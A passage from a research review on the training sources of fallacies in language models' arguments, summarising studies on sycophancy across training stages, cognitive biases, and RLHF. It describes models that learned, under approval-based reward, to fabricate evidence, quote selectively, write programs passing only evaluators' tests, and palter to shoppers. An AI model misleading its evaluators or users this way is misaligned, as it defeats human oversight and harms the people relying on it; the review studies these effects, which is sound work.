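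Mouchel and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by showing each argument and its label to three crowd workers and asking whether they agreed. A majority agreed with GPT-4 in 95.5 per cent of cases. In an earlier exercise, workers had to choose a label themselves, either one of the 13 types or "not a fallacy", and a majority chose the same label for only 47 per cent of 200 arguments. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the task and preferred the simpler question. But a worker who finds a fallacy hard to identify may well accept whatever label they are shown, so the 95.5 per cent probably overstates how often people would have chosen GPT-4's label independently.

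Disagreement about fallacies is hard to avoid when arguments are very short, because they leave most of their premises unstated. In "Zoos should close because animals suffer in them," one reader may see a faulty generalisation from a few bad zoos, and another a fair summary of evidence that the writer had no room to give. The reading depends on which premises the reader fills in, and the meaning of "fallacy" doesn't settle how charitable a judge should be.

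The counts for each type of fallacy are even less reliable. The researchers labelled 200 arguments themselves and found that GPT-4 often labelled as faulty generalisations arguments that they considered false causes. The low and steady numbers of false causes in the table may therefore be partly due to how GPT-4 labels arguments. The researchers also found more fallacies of relevance than GPT-4 did.

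Mistral's small model appears both in this study and in the Ship of Theseus debates, and both studies took their 13 categories from the same source. In this study, before any warning, GPT-4 found 21 circular arguments out of 100, one fallacy of relevance and no fallacies of credibility. In the debates, the classifier found mostly fallacies of relevance and credibility. The topics and prompts were different, and perhaps the exact version of the model was too, but the kinds of fallacy a model commits are unlikely to change so completely from one task to another. Much of the difference probably comes from the use of different judges.

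### Models and people answering the same posts

A count of fallacies in models' arguments would mean more next to a count for people in the same situation. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, compared models with people on Change My View, a forum where posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their mind. The posts and comments date from before 2016, so no language model wrote them. The researchers had Llama-2, Mistral's small model and GPT-3.5 (which powered early versions of ChatGPT) reply to the same posts. They gave each model the post, then told it that it had one chance to change the poster's view.

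Dönmez and Falenska, however, measured persuasive tactics rather than fallacies. They used classifiers to detect nine "social dimensions" in each text, such as sharing knowledge, expressing trust in the other person and pointing to similarities. Nearly every message from the models expressed trust, often with an opening like the one in the paper's title, but trust was the second rarest of the nine in the human comments that had won a delta. Compared with those comments, the models' messages had 47 per cent lower odds of sharing knowledge and 39 per cent lower odds of pointing to a similarity, the two tactics that most distinguished the winning human comments from the rest.

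So the models were not reproducing the habits of the forum's successful commenters. Dönmez and Falenska attribute the models' style to training on human preferences, which is plausible because people like to feel understood. In a test with 100 posts, crowd workers judged 83 per cent of the time that GPT-3.5's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than the comment that had actually changed it. The workers were guessing about somebody else's mind, but training on human approval rewards replies that win this kind of judgment.

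Imitation could produce the same style. The corpus contains far more than one forum, and the examples in instruction tuning may well show a polite assistant that begins by acknowledging the user's view. Dönmez and Falenska describe Mistral's model as the only one of the three that is not a chat model. If it had only been through instruction tuning, as this description suggests, the style doesn't require preference training. Even then, the style might come from preference training indirectly, because developers sometimes use other models' answers as examples for instruction tuning. The study compares finished models, so it can't separate these possibilities.

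The same difficulty would arise if someone counted fallacies in these replies and found that models and people committed them equally often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both rates are 10 per cent. The model may have learned this rate from the forum in pretraining and kept it. Or instruction tuning on careful examples may have lowered its rate to 4 per cent, and a reward for convincing arguments may then have raised it back to 10. The count would be the same in both cases, but changing the reward would reduce the fallacies only in the second.

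## Comparing training stages and swapping training data

To test whether a training stage causes an error, researchers need a copy of the model from before that stage, or a way to repeat the stage with a change. Developers of commercial models usually provide neither. Outsiders can count the fallacies in a commercial model's arguments and vary the prompt, but they can't check which fallacies the base model already produced. A few developers publish their training data, procedure and a checkpoint from each stage, so anyone can run the same test on every checkpoint, or retrain the model on different data and see whether the error changes.

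The experiments in this section compared training stages or swapped training data to study cognitive biases, sycophancy and mathematical problem solving. None of them counted fallacies in persuasive arguments, so they provide evidence about the source of those fallacies only by analogy.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether models get their cognitive biases from pretraining or from instruction tuning. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from rational judgment. The one closest to a fallacy is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows from the premises. Someone with this bias might accept that penguins are birds because birds have feathers and penguins have feathers. The conclusion is true, but the reasoning is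 invalid because things that aren't birds, such as feather pillows, can also have feathers.

The researchers tested for 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers to versions containing something that tends to sway people. In the test for anchoring, the model chooses what share of a company's resources to allocate, and the biased version first asks whether the share should be more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model leaned the way people do and zero means no systematic effect.

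The two main models were OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's older T5-11B. Their developers had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each model on both datasets, a procedure they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some starting values, for a total of 12 models. Models tuned on the same dataset should resemble each other if biases come from instruction data, while models with the same base should resemble each other if biases come from pretraining.

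Chance alone changed some scores a great deal. In three runs that differed only in the random seed, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. To save resources, the researchers trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. The resulting models' average scores correlated only moderately with those of the original, fully tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

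They therefore compared whole patterns of bias. Each model's scores form a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how much two models differ. The silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the model's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. An average near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means that the groups hardly differ. The table gives the results for the main experiment, with one score per bias and with one score per test scenario, and for a check on versions of Llama-2 and Mistral.

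| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, per bias | OLMo and T5, per scenario | Llama-2 and Mistral, per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| An algorithm that sees only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Pretraining explained the patterns better than instruction data in every comparison. With one score per bias, models with different bases were on average 12 per cent further apart than models with the same base, while the equivalent figure for instruction data was only 4 per cent. A clustering algorithm that sorted the models into two groups did not achieve a higher silhouette score than the division by base model, but that score was still low, at 0.104. Much of the difference between the models came from neither source, and some of it was noise between seeds.

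The Llama-2 and Mistral check used six models that other groups had fully tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a random division would match the base models one time in ten. The check is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is useful mainly because Llama-2 and Mistral are similar in size and design, whereas T5 and OLMo are very different.

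Belief bias gave one of the clearest results. On the test's valid arguments, all six OLMo models had negative scores, averaging −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan. All six T5 models had positive scores, averaging 0.08 with Tulu-2 and 0.10 with Flan. Changing the instruction data made almost no difference. But the original tuned T5 had scored 0.50, so the experiment reproduced the direction of its bias much better than the size.

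This is good evidence that the base model matters, but not that biased human text is the reason. "Pretraining" here covers every difference between T5 and OLMo, including size and internal design as well as corpora. The result also depends on how much the two instruction datasets differ. Both contain mostly ordinary, helpful answers, so they may differ less in whatever affects bias than the two base models do. A dataset full of bad arguments might have changed the models much more.

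Instruction tuning also had a large effect that the grouping can't show, because every model in the comparison had been through it. On the belief-bias test's invalid arguments, the part closest to accepting a fallacy, the base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.00 and 0.03. After their developers' instruction tuning, they scored 0.53 and 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates a latent bias, which tuning then exposes. They could be right, since the base models may have shown no bias only because they couldn't do the task. They scored 28.6 and 23.0 per cent on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, and a model that is guessing won't favour believable conclusions. But instruction tuning may instead create the bias, with the base model determining its direction. Under both explanations, the bias would be rarer without the base model's contribution or without the tuning,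 so both count as sources.

### Sycophancy at each stage

Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy. Their main evidence is that people, and reward models trained on people's judgments, often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. This shows that the reward can favour sycophancy, but a model might have been just as sycophantic before preference training.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by testing every published stage of three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three benchmarks. In SycEval, the model answers mathematical and medical questions and then receives objections to its answers, some of which cite an invented paper. The score is the share of objections that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the benchmark by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and beliefs and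 asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50 per cent is neutral. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and other open-ended messages, and measures how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
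|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
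| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the instruction-tuned checkpoint already had at least 92 per cent of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered it in another four, by 3.6 points on average, and made no difference in one. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, so the effect probably depends on the details of the developer's training procedure.

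On SycEval, the base models were the most sycophantic. This seems to support imitation, but part of the reason may be the prompt. The later checkpoints received the objection as a normal turn in a conversation, while the base models, which don't hold conversations, received a transcript in which the objection came just before the words "Revised Answer:". A good model of text would predict a different answer after that heading, whether or not it had any tendency to please. SmolLM3 also had a checkpoint between pretraining and instruction tuning. It scored only 24.5 per cent, and instruction tuning more than doubled that score.

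ELEPHANT shows more clearly what instruction tuning added. In the human advice that comes with the benchmark, 19 per cent of answers validated the user's feelings. The base models did so in 22 to 30 per cent of all their answers, or 37 to 47 per cent of their coherent ones. After instruction tuning, they did so in 65 to 84 per cent. The excessive sympathy that Dönmez and Falenska found in models' replies on Change My View could therefore have come from instruction tuning alone. But the base models already accepted the user's premises in at least 80 per cent of their answers to the same questions.

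The 92 per cent figure understates the effect of preference training in some cases, because it compares total scores, which include the sycophancy that the base model started with, and high scores have little room to rise. Odds are a better measure, for the same reason as in the theory of reward training. For Tülu 3 on the Perez benchmark, instruction tuning multiplied the odds of siding with the user by about 2.2, and preference training multiplied them by another 2.1. For OLMo 3, instruction tuning multiplied the odds by 1.5, preference training by only 1.2, and the final stage by 3.2. That final stage was also reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can verify. It is not obvious why such rewards would make a model agree with people's opinions, but the result means that reward training in general may still be a major cause of sycophancy even if preference training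 is not.

### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to measure how sycophantic the training data was. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 450 questions in which one of two lettered answers agreed with the user, and recorded the activations for each answer. They used the average difference between the agreeing and disagreeing activations as a direction in the model's internal space. To check whether this direction affected behaviour, they added it to the activations while the model answered 20 new prompts. A judge's sycophancy ratings rose from 23 to 50 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 for OLMo 3.

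They then gave each training example the score

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v

where ā(x) is the example's average activation, μ is the average over the sampled training data, and v is the sycophancy direction, scaled to length 1. Instruction and preference data had the same average score for SmolLM3, at 0.025. Instruction data scored higher for Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001) and lower for OLMo 3 (0.052 against 0.066). But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all instruction data.

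The scores may partly measure something other than sycophancy. Many high-scoring examples described named people and used words like "pleased" and "glad", and strong steering made the models answer "Agree" even when the sycophantic answer was to disagree. The number of examples is a poor guide to the influence of preference training, which depends on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers scored higher on average for all three models, so preference training was pushing towards sycophancy, even though the benchmarks often showed no increase.

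A further difficulty, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that other models that had been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the instruction data. Some of the apparent effect of instruction tuning may therefore have started with people's preferences. As a first check, the researchers scored a dataset of human preferences from Stanford and found it less sycophantic than either kind of training data. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, because the developers of the earlier models probably used different preference data.

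### Controlling what pretraining supplies

A stronger test is to choose the pretraining data and then see how reward training changes the model. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included up to three collections of solved problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are short computer programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code in another style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose, so the researchers could tell which collection a model was imitating. They then used reinforcement learning on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

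The models quickly began to write almost everything in a single format. Those with 150 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, usually settled on TinyGSM, which gave them the most correct answers. In one case, TinyGSM made up only 28 per cent of the solutions at the start, against 62 per cent for OpenMathInstruct1, but it became the dominant format within one pass through the training questions. The formula for ideal reward training describes this kind of amplification, in which a better rewarded habit displaces a more common one.

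But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the corpus, the model settled on that format instead, and its accuracy fell. The starting shares were about the same as before and TinyGSM was still the more accurate format, so the formula would have predicted TinyGSM both times. Model size also mattered. With all three collections in the corpus, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM, while a billion-parameter model settled on prose, its least common format at the start. We therefore can't reliably predict which habit reward training will amplify just from how often the model shows each one and how much reward each one earns.

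Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that a model can also keep several habits through reward training and learn when to use each. They invented an unfamiliar arithmetic, with new symbols for the numbers 0 to 10, and two kinds of problem. In one, the model applies a series of operations to a known number, which suits working forwards. In the other, it gets the result and has to find the starting number, which suits working backwards. The researchers instruction-tuned copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of the two, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on longer problems.

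| Solutions in the instruction data | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, assigned at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model trained on both methods learned within about 40 training steps to match the method to the problem, and then got better at carrying out the method it chose. The others never learned the method missing from their earlier training. A persuading model might similarly learn to use statistics with one audience and anecdotes with another, if its earlier training included both. A fallacy that is rare on average could then become common in arguments aimed at the people it persuades.

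### Does reinforcement learning create anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the main case that it doesn't. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes solutions the base model can already find more likely, it should help most when k is small, and the base model should catch up as k grows.

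In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematical benchmark called Minerva, the base version of a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than the trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the working for the hardest school maths problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

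Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than amplify existing abilities. Yuan and colleagues (2025) first trained models on two operations separately. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to apply one operation to the result of the other, which they had never seen done. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining. Performance improved even when the models had many attempts at each problem, which amplification alone wouldn't predict. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning helped with chains of three to five problems only if the instruction data had already included chains of two.

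*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer depends on what the model can already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none, while the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, succeeded in 48 per cent of its attempts.

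Before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, again with 64 attempts at each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, and zero successes in the 9,600 attempts on the test problems would be unsurprising. Reinforcement learning appears to have created a new skill, but whether it did so or amplified a very rare one is partly a matter of definition. It did need occasional successes to work. When Qu gave the other two models 100 examples of combined problems, they began to succeed in about 5 or 6 per cent of attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 31 and 45 per cent.

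New combinations may be easier to learn in persuasion than in these tasks. Qu's models received a reward only when the whole solution was correct. In the Old Bailey games, an argument with an invented witness can receive some reward even without a false cause, so training could strengthen each move separately. None of these experiments tested this.

The dispute also matters less for the source of fallacies than it might seem, because a reward that makes a rare fallacy common is one of its sources even if the model first learned the fallacy in pretraining. There would be evidence that reward training created a fallacy only if the base model never produced it, even in thousands of attempts.

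### From biases and sycophancy to fallacies

Belief bias is the best substitute for fallacies among these measures because it concerns the link between premises and conclusion, but the test measures how a model judges arguments, not how it writes them. Some of the other biases resemble particular fallacies. For example, survivorship bias, attending to successes and ignoring failures, is similar to the hasty generalisation from one successful cannabis smoker. However, most of the tests only record a choice. A model that allocates more money after seeing the 74 per cent figure has been influenced by something irrelevant, but it hasn't offered an argument that could contain a fallacy.

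Sycophancy is a worse substitute because a sycophantic model moves towards the user's belief, while a persuading model tries to change it. A reply that agrees with the user may contain no argument, and sycophancy scores would miss a model that learned to defend its own wrong answers more convincingly, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained on human approval. The two problems overlap when a model accepts a user's false claim and then has to defend it, like the models in *Truth or Sophistry?* that had to argue for false claims. Most of those arguments failed. A training stage that made a model more sycophantic could therefore increase its fallacies without making it worse at drawing inferences.

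Instruction data may matter more for fallacies than it did for biases in the cross-tuning experiment. When Mouchel and colleagues tuned Llama-2 and Mistral on the same example arguments, the gap between the two models' fallacy rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 2, and faulty generalisation became by far the most common type in both. However, the topics also changed between the two tests, and there was no second set of example arguments to swap in, so this is only half of a cross-tuning experiment. The models may have become so similar because their instruction data, unlike Flan and Tulu-2, consisted entirely of arguments.

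## Training on human approval

Sycophancy and cognitive biases are only indirect measures of bad arguments. Wen and colleagues studied how a model argues, in what they describe as the first systematic test of whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers, and found that it does. This is good evidence that rewarding models for approval makes their errors harder to notice, but weaker evidence that it makes fallacies more common.

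### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues took questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and kept two answers to each, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. They instruction-tuned a small version of Llama-2 and then trained it with RLHF to choose an answer and argue for it. They did two RLHF runs, each with its own reward model. One reward model had learned to predict people's verdicts on answers with arguments attached. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies and say which is better.

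In the programming task, another small model wrote Python programs for problems that came with 34 tests on average. In a pilot study, evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, and 0 to all others. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

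Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and 10 students, mostly of computing, had ten minutes to check each program. The evaluators earned more when they were right, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. It covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

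| | Questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models' outputs were correct hardly more often than before, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first column, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. In each column, the error rate rose for at least 71 per cent of evaluators. The programming result is less certain because it comes from only ten people, and the increase was barely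 significant (p = 0.049).

The false-positive rate increased by 24 points even though the people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, so the effect does not require hurried judgments in the training data.

### How the wrong answers changed

The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and evaluators noticed. Afterwards, the invented evidence looked relevant and authoritative, like the statistics about open access.

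The trained model also selected evidence more effectively. One question asked whether the Belphins, the rulers of Earth in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. The model wrongly chose aliens and quoted lines about the stars from the story, and an evaluator accepted the answer because it seemed to have the necessary evidence. Selective quotation is closer to a fallacy than to a fabrication, because the quoted lines may be genuine but don't support the conclusion once the reader knows what the model left out.

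Wen and colleagues' main example of a subtle fallacy comes from a question about how hybrid open-access journals differ from full open-access journals. The correct answer is that hybrid journals still charge readers for some of their articles. The trained model instead argued as follows:

1. Hybrid journals let authors pay to have an article published open access.
2. Therefore, hybrid journals use "green" open access.
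3. Full open-access journals only let authors pay to have an article published open access.
4. Therefore, full open-access journals use "gold" open access.

The fact that authors can pay leads to "green" in line 2 and "gold" in line 4, so it can't distinguish the two. Evaluators still found the logic reasonable. Wen and colleagues call this a causal fallacy, but the argument isn't really about causes, and the fault is closer to an irrelevant premise. Before RLHF, the model had defended the same answer by calling hybrid journals a mix of green and gold. An evaluator saw immediately that this would not make green the difference between them.

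RLHF also removed some faults. The earlier model sometimes made the serious mistake of defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, while the trained model was more consistent. The total number of faults may even have fallen, but Wen and colleagues describe examples and don't count fallacies. Their examples suggest that obvious faults gave way to ones that people overlook.

The programs changed in a similar way. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests and was easier to read, which helped the evaluator find the mistake.

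The task itself may have encouraged some of the fabrications. Wen and colleagues' summary of the training data lists the question and the two answers as the model's input, but not the passage. Without it, the model would almost certainly have had to invent its quotations. However, they also report that the model quoted real fragments, which it is unlikely to have done without the passage, so the summary may be incomplete.

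### Rewarding correct answers instead

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a more accurate reward, which the model earned only by choosing the correct answer or writing a program that passed all its tests. They had people evaluate the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than it had with approval-based rewards.

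This control is important because reinforcement learning might have made errors more convincing regardless of what it rewarded. For example, further training might make a small model write more fluently, and people might trust fluent writing. But both runs used the same starting model and training procedure, so the different reward is the best explanation for the difference in how often people were misled.

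The control doesn't show that the reward caused the fallacies, though. The more accurate reward didn't depend on the model's arguments, which were generally unconvincing after training. Many evaluators chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as not approving. An unconvincing argument can contain as many fallacies as a convincing one, so the control model's arguments may have been just as fallacious, but in ways that people noticed. To find out, someone would have to count the fallacies in both models' arguments for the same wrong answers.

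It is also unclear whether the trained model could detect its own errors. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had detected bad programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model.

### Misleading shoppers

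*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared what models claimed with what they appeared to believe. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech made without regard for the truth. In the main experiment, a model helps a shopper choose among three products. The shopper sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature, while the model also has a list of features, which may be incomplete. The researchers tested two small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the models claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

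| Model | Information on the list | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3-8b | Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | Feature not mentioned | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama-2-7b | Product lacks the feature | 18.8% | 70.9% |

To estimate a model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and recorded the probability that it gave to each answer. They then calculated a "bullshit index":

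BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is near 0 when the claims closely follow the beliefs, or consistently contradict them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It increased by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained models could still identify the truth, but that their claims depended on it much less.

This supports the reward explanation over the reasoning explanation, since the models seem to have made claims they could have recognised as false. The evidence isn't conclusive because a model may give the right answer to a multiple-choice question without using the same information when it writes a sales pitch.

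Liang and colleagues also looked for four kinds of misleading language. Empty rhetoric sounds good but adds nothing. Paltering uses true statements to mislead, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. Weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say", and unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence. The next table gives the reported increases in such language after RLHF in the shopping test, on a set of political questions, and on BullshitEval, a benchmark in which assistants give advice or recommend products. The figures for the political questions and BullshitEval are approximate and come from Llama-3-8b.

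| Form | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

Paltering is the closest of these to a fallacy, because its premises are true but don't support the conclusion the listener is meant to draw. It also became more harmful after RLHF. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form reduced the value of shoppers' decisions, and the coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the one for unverified claims hardly changed (−0.58 to −0.53). Training on approval seems to have favoured faults that people don't catch, as in Wen and colleagues' examples.

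The counts are uncertain. A language model labelled the responses, and although it agreed with the majority of human raters in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18). This model would have made mistakes on responses from both before and after RLHF, but not necessarily equally often, because it might mistake an enthusiastic style for empty rhetoric.

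These results extend Wen and colleagues' finding to a new setting, but the comparison has no control run with a different reward, so it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding satisfaction from that of further training. The increases were also much smaller outside the shop, which suggests that the habits only partly carried over to other kinds of conversation.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured changes in people's opinions instead of their approval. Their three experiments involved 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them, and a control group had no such conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769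 claims the models made. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Training after pretraining made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 per cent. One of the training methods used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a participant's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. The reward model wasn't used to retrain the persuading model. With two open Llama models, this method increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points, from a baseline of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

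The researchers also instruction-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This had no clear effect on persuasion (+0.3 points) but increased accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas selecting replies for persuasiveness reduced accuracy. The tuned models were imitating other language models, some of them larger and perhaps more accurate, rather than people, so this is not a direct comparison between imitating people and training on reward.

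Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of opinion change, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. The most effective prompt was an instruction to provide facts and evidence. With this prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Nobody retrained the model between prompts, so asking for more facts can reduce accuracy without any new reward.

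False claims don't seem to have helped persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. In Wen and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the invented evidence itself helped convince the evaluator.

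The study measured a loss of accuracy, not an increase in fallacies. The figures for GPT-4o imply that the prompt for facts raised the number of true claims in a conversation from about 8 to 16, and the number of false claims from about 2 to 10. The extra true claims could have given the model's conclusions better support or been irrelevant to them, and fact-checking each claim separately can't show which.

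### What preference data records

The reward in RLHF comes from data about people, which blurs the contrast between imitation and reward. Developers usually assume that the probability of a person preferring response y to response y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

They then adjust the reward r until these probabilities fit the verdicts in the preference data. This is known as the Bradley–Terry model. The procedure resembles pretraining, except that the reward model learns to imitate people's judgments instead of their writing. People can have different weaknesses as judges than as writers. Someone who would never write that a bus route caused a crime wave might still accept that claim from a confident stranger.

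Suppose that people compare responses that contain a certain fault with responses that don't, and choose the faulty one in a share w of cases. If nothing else about the responses matters, the fitted difference in reward is log(w/(1 − w)). Putting this into the formula for ideal reward training gives

new odds = old odds × (w/(1 − w))^(1/β)

where the odds are those of the model producing the fault. People who notice a fallacy will usually reject it, so w is below one half and training makes the fallacy rarer. If they overlook the fallacy and it doesn't make the argument any more appealing, w is one half and nothing changes. The fallacy becomes more common only if people overlook or forgive it and it also makes the argument more appealing. Preference data therefore records both which faults people miss and which of those they find convincing.

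Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result, which allows responses with the same fault to earn different rewards. In the notation used above, the change in the share of faulty responses is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share before reward training, Z is the same constant as before, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) for responses with and without the fault. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for choosing the best of several responses, the method that Hackenburg and colleagues used. They conclude that training amplifies a bias that comes from the reward, and ultimately from the people who compared the responses. But the formula also contains p, so the starting model matters too. Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages suggests that instruction tuning may already have made p high for sycophancy.

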